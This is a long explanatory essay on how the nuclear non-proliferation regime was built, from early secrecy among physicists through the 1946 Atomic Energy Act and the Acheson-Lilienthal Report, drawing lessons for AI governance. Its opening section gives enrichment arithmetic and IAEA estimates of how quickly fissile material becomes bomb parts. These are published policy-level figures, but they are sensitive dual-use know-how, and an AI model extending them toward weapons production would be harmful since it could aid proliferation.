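# How Governments and Scientists Built the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime, and What It Offers AI Governance

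## What the non-proliferation regime controls, and who takes part

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the body of treaties, agencies, inspections and export rules that governments have built since 1945 to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other four, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, do not have that status.

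People who work on AI governance study this history because AI also has civil and military uses that are hard to separate, and because some of them have proposed an international agency modeled on the IAEA. They want to know what such an agency could inspect, and why governments accepted some control schemes and refused others.

### From ore to reactor fuel or a bomb

The non-proliferation regime mainly controls fissile material, which is material that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Reactors and fission bombs run on the same process. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself.

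In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, explained to the public in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They thought this made control feasible, and that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Thorium, which is somewhat more common, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Their point has held up, since even the hydrogen bomb, which gets energy from fusing light atoms, needs a fission bomb to set it off.

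Natural uranium can't be used as a nuclear explosive, and it is too weak to fuel most reactors. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a specific number of neutrons) that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 5 percent for most power reactors and preferably to more than 90 percent for bombs.

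The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Plants today usually use gas centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. That gas goes forward to the next centrifuge, while the poorer gas goes back to the previous one. Significant enrichment takes a chain of hundreds or thousands of machines.

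Reactor fuel and bomb uranium can come out of the same kind of plant. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), works out how far apart they really are. The amount of raw uranium is simple bookkeeping, since no atoms of either isotope disappear along the way. For each kilogram of product the plant must take in this many kilograms of feed:

F/P = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

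Here x_p is the share of uranium-235 in the product, x_f the share in the feed and x_t the share left in the waste. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent left in the waste, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, and a kilogram of bomb uranium at 93 percent takes 232. The work of separating heavy atoms from light ones is measured in separative work units. Reactor fuel takes about 7.3 units per kilogram and bomb uranium takes 202.

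Reactor fuel is closer to bomb uranium than those figures suggest. An operator who already has a stock of fuel enriched to 5 percent needs 19.7 kilograms of it, and only 58 more units of work, to make a kilogram at 93 percent. Making that fuel took about 144 units, so 71 percent of the work was done before the operator did anything that a commercial fuel supplier would not do. The early stage takes the most work because it handles the most material. Going from 0.7 to 5 percent removes some 212 of the original 232 kilograms, which leaves only about 20 for the later stages. Holdren puts uranium at 60 percent enrichment 97 percent of the way to weapon quality.

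The scale of civilian enrichment makes this problem worse. A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, and enriching the uranium for it takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges. Holdren's figures imply that the same machines could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another, or nearly 30 implosion bombs, a design that squeezes a core with explosives and needs less uranium. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* reports that South Africa used one technique, based on a device called a vortex tube, to enrich uranium to 3 to 5 percent for reactor fuel and to 80 to 93 percent for weapons.

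Another route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns over hours and days into plutonium-239, which is fissile. An ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor therefore makes plutonium even if its owner doesn't want any. Some of the plutonium splits in the reactor and adds to its power, and the rest stays in the used fuel. Canada's heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so a state with one of these reactors can make plutonium without enriching uranium.

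Extracting plutonium from used fuel is called reprocessing. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they can be separated chemically. The dominant method is to dissolve the used fuel in nitric acid and draw off the uranium and plutonium. According to Physics Today, the United States and other countries used this method in their weapons programmes, and commercial plants outside the United States have used it too.

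American scientists developed reprocessing as a weapons technology during the Second World War, and some of the plutonium they separated went into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, according to *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). The civilian case for reprocessing came later, from a fear that cheap uranium would run out, but it did not. India used a programme of breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume, as civilian cover for a reprocessing plant that served its weapons programme. By 2020 the world had about 540 tons of separated plutonium, of which 316 tons was civilian.

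Before any power reactor existed, Barnard and colleagues wrote that atomic energy for peace and atomic energy for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". In a 1959 speech to the United Nations, quoted in the lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, said that states without nuclear weapons were now building power reactors. He said their governments would find it harder and harder to resist domestic pressure to build weapons too.

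The two paths part only near the end, when somebody turns the material into metal, shapes it and fits it with explosives. This last stretch can be short. The IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), estimates the time a state would need to produce finished metal parts for a bomb, on the assumption that it has prepared everything else beforehand:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
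|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235, or thorium | 3–12 months |

The non-proliferation regime focuses on nuclear material, and on the enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce it in weapons-usable form, because inspectors who wait for unmistakable signs of a bomb will probably come too late.

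The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which the making of a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). The 20 percent threshold is a convention with some basis in physics. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, estimates that a first bomb would take about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but more than 200 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. Moore points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity, though many people take it for the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that advanced programmes can manage with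 3.5.

### Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament

*The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025) distinguishes non-proliferation from arms control and disarmament, terms that people often use interchangeably. Non-proliferation limits the number of states that have a weapon. Arms control limits the armaments of rivals who already have them, so that neither side has reason to strike first. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces, was arms control. In an extreme case, arms control can allow one side to build up if that restores a balance. Disarmament, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, aims to get rid of the weapon.

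Counter-proliferation means stopping a weapons programme by force, sabotage or seizure of goods. Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example. Daase and Kuhn doubt that such measures have lasting effects.

Non-proliferation is unequal by design, since it lets the states that have nuclear weapons keep them. Daase and Kuhn describe it as fundamentally a way of maintaining those states' power over everyone else, which seems too strong, because a state without the bomb gains a good deal if its neighbour has none either. Ireland, which had no bomb and wanted none, brought the idea of a treaty to the UN. But the resentment among states without the bomb is real, and their governments came to insist that a treaty against new arsenals should also do something about existing ones. Specialists call the spread of weapons to new states horizontal proliferation, and the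 growth and improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Daase and Kuhn credit the NPT with much of the difference, though how much of it the treaty caused is disputed.

### The United Nations bodies

Much of the bargaining took place in or around the United Nations. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations on questions of peace and security. The Security Council is much smaller, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Its permanent members are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, and each can veto any decision that is not merely procedural. A decision takes nine votes today, as the United Nations explains in *Vote and Majority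 Required*, and took seven in the early years, but the permanent members have had the veto from the start. A control scheme that depended on the Council therefore could not bind the United States or the Soviet Union against its will.

This was a problem for the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the Assembly created on 24 January 1946 by the very first resolution it passed, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946). The vote was 47 to none. Britain had submitted the draft on behalf of six governments, the American and the Soviet among them, so the later rivals started out in agreement. The Commission's members were the states on the Security Council, plus Canada whenever it had no seat there. The General Assembly asked them for proposals on four matters:

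- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, to the extent needed to keep its use peaceful;
- the removal of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied from states that cheated.

The Commission could only make proposals. It reported to the Security Council and took directions from it on security matters, so any enforcement plan would eventually be subject to the veto.

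By the 1960s the work had moved to Geneva. In December 1961 the American and Soviet delegates, Adlai Stevenson and Valerian Zorin, jointly proposed what became the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The minutes of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961) record the debate. The new body combined the ten members of an earlier committee, five from each Cold War bloc, with eight states that belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France was a member but never took its seat.

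The delegates had different ideas about the new members' role. Nigeria's delegate spoke of acting as an impartial observer who could keep the two camps from clashing. Argentina had been left out, and its delegate objected to how the two powers had picked the members. Stevenson also recorded a substantive disagreement over verification. The United States wanted it to cover the forces a state kept as well as those it gave up, and had dropped a sentence saying so only to restart talks. Zorin conceded that the two sides had not agreed on control.

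In March 1962 one of the Committee's sub-committees took over the talks on banning nuclear tests. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), by the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev, dates the NPT negotiations in the Committee and the Assembly from September 1966 to June 1968. It also describes confidential American-Soviet conversations alongside the public sessions, in which officials tried out wording "on a personal basis" so that neither government was committed to it. The states without nuclear weapons did not simply follow the two major powers once they had a draft treaty, although Nigeria's delegate had remarked in 1961 that the others followed when those two agreed.

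### Main dates, 1938–1997

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, discover the fission of uranium |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for international control |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
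| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for control to the Commission |
| August 1946 | The US Atomic Energy Act becomes law |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| March 1957 | Six West European states sign the treaty founding Euratom, their joint atomic energy body |
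| July 1957 | The IAEA's statute enters into force |
| October 1958 | Ireland submits its first draft resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons |
| October 1958 | American, British and Soviet negotiators open test-ban talks in Geneva |
| March 1962 | The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee begins work |
| August 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
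| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |
| May 1974 | India explodes a nuclear device |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War |
| May 1995 | The NPT's parties extend it indefinitely |
| May 1997 | The IAEA's board approves the Model Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access |

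## Scientists' warnings and the US Atomic Energy Act, 1939–1946

Physicists tried to control nuclear weapons before any government did. They started in early 1939, within weeks of the news of fission, by asking one another to hold back a few papers.

### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the proposal met a cool response. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they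 were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he raised the possibility of a chain reaction with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

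Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the question, that physicists in New York might agree to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

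The exact number was still unpublished. Fermi and Szilard had made their own measurements at Columbia, and the physicists there sent off their papers the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard and a friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along.

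Joliot refused to withhold publication. The reasons Weart gives make the decision look less careless than it sometimes does. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected reactors long before bombs, and money for reactor research would be harder to get if somebody else published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind this unprecedented pact, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have impressed them more. They also thought the secret was out, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

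On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them alerted the British government, and three others wrote to ministries in Berlin. By the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt that summer, and Roosevelt had set up a small uranium committee. When Szilard asked it to impose secrecy, an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. So Szilard tried to keep papers from publication one at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded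 a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on what we now call plutonium. He proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, who had more to lose than established ones by not publishing.

This was too haphazard to last. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he used the position to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. The editors agreed, and his committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he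 would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was complete, without any government involvement.

### What the secrecy achieved

Katja Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, examined Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she thinks he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

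Most of the argument is about how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. In 1940 Fermi measured carbon's absorption and found it was very low. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side. German physicists later gave up on graphite and never got enough heavy water. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, also thinks the secrecy probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, though he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate value for graphite in 1940 and the Germans seem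 not to have noticed.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a better reason for doubt. They used modern data to recalculate the wartime measurements of neutron absorption, which is expressed as a cross section in millibarns. Lower is better. Their figure is about 3.2 for pure carbon, 4.1 for the graphite that Fermi used in the first reactor, and 7.7 for the purest graphite that Germany made in bulk, which contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber. A German theorist had put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8. American manufacturers could make graphite from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had already predicted a value of 3 for pure carbon, the same as Fermi's secret result. Park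 and colleagues don't discuss secrecy, but if they are right, the Germans would have learned little they could use from Fermi's paper.

Turner's plutonium paper is a similar case. Ord thinks publishing it would have moved other countries towards a plutonium bomb, but German scientists worked out the idea themselves within two months. Secrecy also led Soviet scientists to guess that the Americans were building a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

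The censorship system lasted and grew. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes how Breit's arrangement with the journals became secrecy under civilian officials and, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who built the system thought it was temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Wellerstein considers the system Szilard's most important contribution. He rates the letter to Roosevelt much lower, because the uranium committee achieved little and the serious American effort began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

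### Bohr and the Franck Report

Roosevelt kept decisions about the bomb within a small circle. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, told the scientists not to discuss policy. Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, was famous enough to ignore this order. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union, and wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it and to bring the Soviets into a system of control.

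Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 but failed to persuade him. In August he saw Roosevelt and came away encouraged. Ord writes that Bohr convinced the president, but that is hard to believe given the agreement Roosevelt signed a few weeks later. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* of 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.

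One cause of the suspicion was that Bohr had been in touch with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice with no official role in the project. Bush discussed this with General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, and recorded in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that neither of them saw much danger that Bohr would reveal the more secret matters. Bush complained instead, in a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) two days later, that Roosevelt had settled postwar atomic relations with Churchill without asking the Americans who had studied the subject. Bush's own views were fairly close to Bohr's. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, he had told Roosevelt that he expected open scientific publication after the war and hoped the Russians would take part.

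Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose from Bohr's plan, since Soviet spies had been reporting on the British work from 1941 and later got detailed designs from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He is less sure that the plan would have prevented the Cold War. Stalin already knew about the bomb and had his own project, so an official announcement could have earned some goodwill but probably not much more.

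The next attempt came from the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 1 June 1945 the government's Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. As the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts, the physicist Arthur Compton brought this news to the laboratory, and scientists there formed a committee under James Franck. Szilard was one of its seven members, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report.

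The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (11 June 1945), usually called the Franck Report, argues that the United States could not keep a monopoly. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union was so large that it must have uranium. Greater industrial strength would give the Americans more bombs, but it would not protect their cities from a surprise attack. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

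From this they argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Other governments would not trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it, and without trust there could be no agreement on control. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, after which America could say to the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If an agreement seemed unlikely, they wrote, the United States should not even demonstrate the bomb early, because other countries would race in earnest to build their own once they knew that it worked.

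The report also contains a first sketch of inspection. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents living at the mines, so that no state had enough for large-scale enrichment. This would be simple but would also rule out nuclear power. If governments trusted each other more, they could allow unlimited production and keep "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". The IAEA's safeguards work more like this second scheme. Franck's committee had already seen its main weakness, that a state could lawfully stockpile fissile material, leave the agreement and quickly turn the material into bombs.

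None of this changed the decision. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration but could not think of one likely to end the war. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* they added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender, but it never reached him. Ord credits the scientists with real foresight and some successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". That seems fair for the wartime record. Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt to make his case but changed neither man's policy, and Szilard's petition had to go through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it.

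### The companies that built the bomb

Private firms did most of the work on the US atomic bomb project. People who compare the bomb with AI, whose most capable systems are now being built by companies, sometimes wrongly say that private firms had no part in the nuclear case. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947), the civilian agency that took over the project from the Army, told Congress that the project had employed a little over 5,000 people directly at the end of 1946, while its operating contractors had employed more than 50,000. At the wartime peak, contractors employed about 125,000.

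| Site | Purpose | Operator | Share of wartime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, gaseous diffusion plant | Enriching uranium | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide | 26% |
| Oak Ridge, electromagnetic plant | Enriching uranium | Tennessee Eastman, part of Eastman Kodak | 24% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | DuPont, then General Electric from 1946 | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bomb | University of California | 4% |

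The cost shares come from Ord. The government paid for and owned the production plants. It covered the operating companies' costs and paid them a fixed fee, so they risked little of their own capital and had no product to sell. DuPont, which a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had accused of profiteering in the First World War, refused a normal fee. It accepted one dollar above its costs, gave up any patents and insisted on leaving once the war was over. General Electric replaced it at Hanford and got the contract to run a new government laboratory for nuclear power.

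These firms made important engineering decisions. DuPont's engineers built the first Hanford reactor with about 2,000 channels for uranium, though the physicists had asked for 1,500. In 1944 the reactor shut down on its own because fission was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons. The operators overcame the problem by loading more uranium into the spare channels.

But a company could not easily refuse the government. In early 1941 Szilard pressed the National Carbon Company to make graphite free of boron, and the company replied that this would take research "of a magnitude that we do not consider desirable to undertake". A year later a physicist from the project told the company's president that he could get the highest priority rating in the war economy. Park and colleagues report that the War Production Board took over the firm's production capacity within a week. National Carbon then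 made its furnaces hotter, ran them twice as long and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap.

### The fight over the 1946 Act

When the war ended, the Army needed a law to give the project a permanent legal basis. War Department lawyers drafted one, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with wide powers over research, allowed serving military officers to sit on it, and set long prison terms for security breaches. May's committee held one day of hearings on the bill.

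Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, partly because they wanted a quick decision. Many younger scientists were furious. Herbert Anderson, whose thesis Szilard had kept out of print in 1940, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington, where they lobbied members of Congress, gave talks and briefed reporters. Their local associations combined into what became the Federation of American Scientists. May had to reopen his hearings, and Szilard testified against the bill. By the end of the year Truman had dropped it.

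The scientists did much better here than Bohr or Franck had. They could now speak in public, and they had allies in Congress who wanted authority over the subject. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that technical experts can play a critical role in such debates but need to be politically savvy. The scientists were quickly learning political skills in late 1945.

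Their main ally was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy. In December he introduced a rival bill with five full-time civilian commissioners and more freedom for research. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had received secrets from a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. Senators added a committee of officers to represent the military and rewrote the section on information, whose title changed from "Dissemination of Information" in McMahon's bill to "Control of Information" in the final law. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Commission took over at the end of the year.

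### What the Act required

The Act made the government the only legal owner of fissile material, and anyone else who owned any had to hand it over, as the National Academies' *The McMahon Act* sets out. The Commission could lend material to researchers. Private companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the mined ore. Except for small research facilities, the Commission had to own the plants that produced fissile material, but it could hire companies to run them.

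Congress barred patents on inventions useful only in making fissile material or atomic weapons, and it cancelled existing ones in return for compensation. Inventors could patent other uses of atomic energy, but the Commission could require a patent's owner to license it. Business groups objected strongly to these rules, and some members of Congress called them socialist. The House voted to weaken them, but the Senate's version survived.

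The Act's rules on information went further than Szilard had asked. They created a category of "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government, until the Commission released it. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. Bush had warned Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

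Britain lost the most from the Act. A later State Department paper shows that even during the war, the American and British governments exchanged information about large plants only case by case. But in September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill full military and commercial collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Few Americans knew of this promise. A note to the official American text of the agreement records that after Roosevelt's death the responsible officials had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for one. Congress, unaware of the promise, passed an Act that banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in 1952. They might have wanted one anyway, but American secrecy gave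 them another reason. Congress did not reopen full cooperation until 1958.

Companies had little to do with writing these rules. Soldiers, scientists and members of Congress fought over them, and business lost on patents, where it had a clear preference. Executives had some influence as advisers. Two of the nine members of the Commission's first scientific advisory committee came from companies, DuPont and United Fruit, and executives helped to draft the American plan for international control in 1946. Firms also had less at stake than AI companies have now. In 1944, Churchill's scientific adviser and Bush had told Roosevelt to expect no important industrial use of atomic energy for perhaps ten years.

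### Private reactors in 1954, private fuel in 1964

That estimate was about right. As nuclear power came closer, companies began to press for different rules. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that industry build reactors with its own money, selling the plutonium to the government and the electricity to the public. The Commission then let several groups of chemical and power companies study the secret technology and report on what they could do with it.

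Congress rewrote the law in 1954. Under the new Atomic Energy Act, private companies could build, own and operate reactors with a licence from the Commission. Their staff could get access to restricted data they needed for civilian work. The companies could also hold ordinary patents on civilian inventions, although for the first five years the Commission could make them share important ones. This time industry helped shape the rules, through its proposals and its testimony to Congress.

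The fissile material still belonged to the government. A company could own a reactor but had to lease the enriched uranium inside it, and the Commission owned the plutonium that the reactor made. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964 and phased out the leases, so that from 1973 power companies had to own their fuel. The government did not sell its enrichment business until 1998.

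## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, 1946–1949

When the UN set up its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, American officials assumed that the other members would wait for a plan from the United States, which did not yet have one. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, whose members included Vannevar Bush and General Groves. The committee wanted people who could work on it nearly full-time, so it appointed five consultants on 23 January.

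David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice president of Monsanto; and Harry Winne, General Electric's vice president in charge of engineering policy. Businessmen therefore made up most of the group that proposed taking uranium mines and plutonium reactors out of private hands, and two of them came from firms with contracts in the atomic project.

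Barnard and colleagues toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and met almost continuously from late February. They disagreed widely at first and expected only to list the options, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. By 16 March they had a unanimous plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer was its main author, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The State Department published the report later that month as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

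### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants concluded that the scheme most people had in mind, which they considered first, would give no security. Under it, governments would promise not to build bombs and would let international inspectors in, but would keep their own reactors and enrichment plants.

Because civil and military work largely coincide, enriching uranium is not in itself a violation. An inspector has to find out what the plant's owner means to do with the product, and keep checking that none of it goes missing. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. They would question staff of any rank, and would need to know where the country's scientists worked, probably including its students. They would also see industrial secrets.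 Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find such inspections as obnoxious as anyone else would.

Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They could not search intelligently for a type of factory they had never heard of, and an agency that only policed other people's work would learn about new methods late. The agency would also fail to attract the scientists it needed. The consultants compared the job to that of the Prohibition squads of the 1920s and doubted that good physicists would want a career of looking for evidence of bad faith.

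The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to national rivalry. If governments may lawfully own plants that are a short step from making a bomb, each will suspect its neighbours of cheating and have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own. Inspectors make this worse, because their job is to question the host country's honesty. On this view, better inspection techniques would not help much, because the system itself gives governments a motive to evade inspection.

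Governments later based the IAEA's safeguards on roughly the scheme that the consultants had rejected. The consultants were right to worry about evasion, but if they meant that governments would never tolerate inspectors, they overstated their case.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do the mining and refining, and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Governments and private firms could do everything else under licence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that some recent proposals for AI revive this idea of an international monopoly on the dangerous work.

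Ownership by the Authority was attractive mainly because it would make cheating easy to recognise. Under a system of inspection, a national uranium mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to work out its purpose. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal whatever its owner said, and other governments could treat it as a warning without waiting to see where the ore went. The same applied to enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. The consultants admitted that a state could hide one such site, but they thought no state could hide the whole chain of sites, from mine to bomb, that a programme large enough to be a threat would need.

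The Authority would still inspect, but much of its inspection would be a by-product of other work. Its geologists would survey the world's uranium and so learn where a secret mine might be. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice and see what was happening there. If its staff suspected a site they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let them in. Because the Authority would develop the technology itself, it could choose plant designs that made theft easy to spot.

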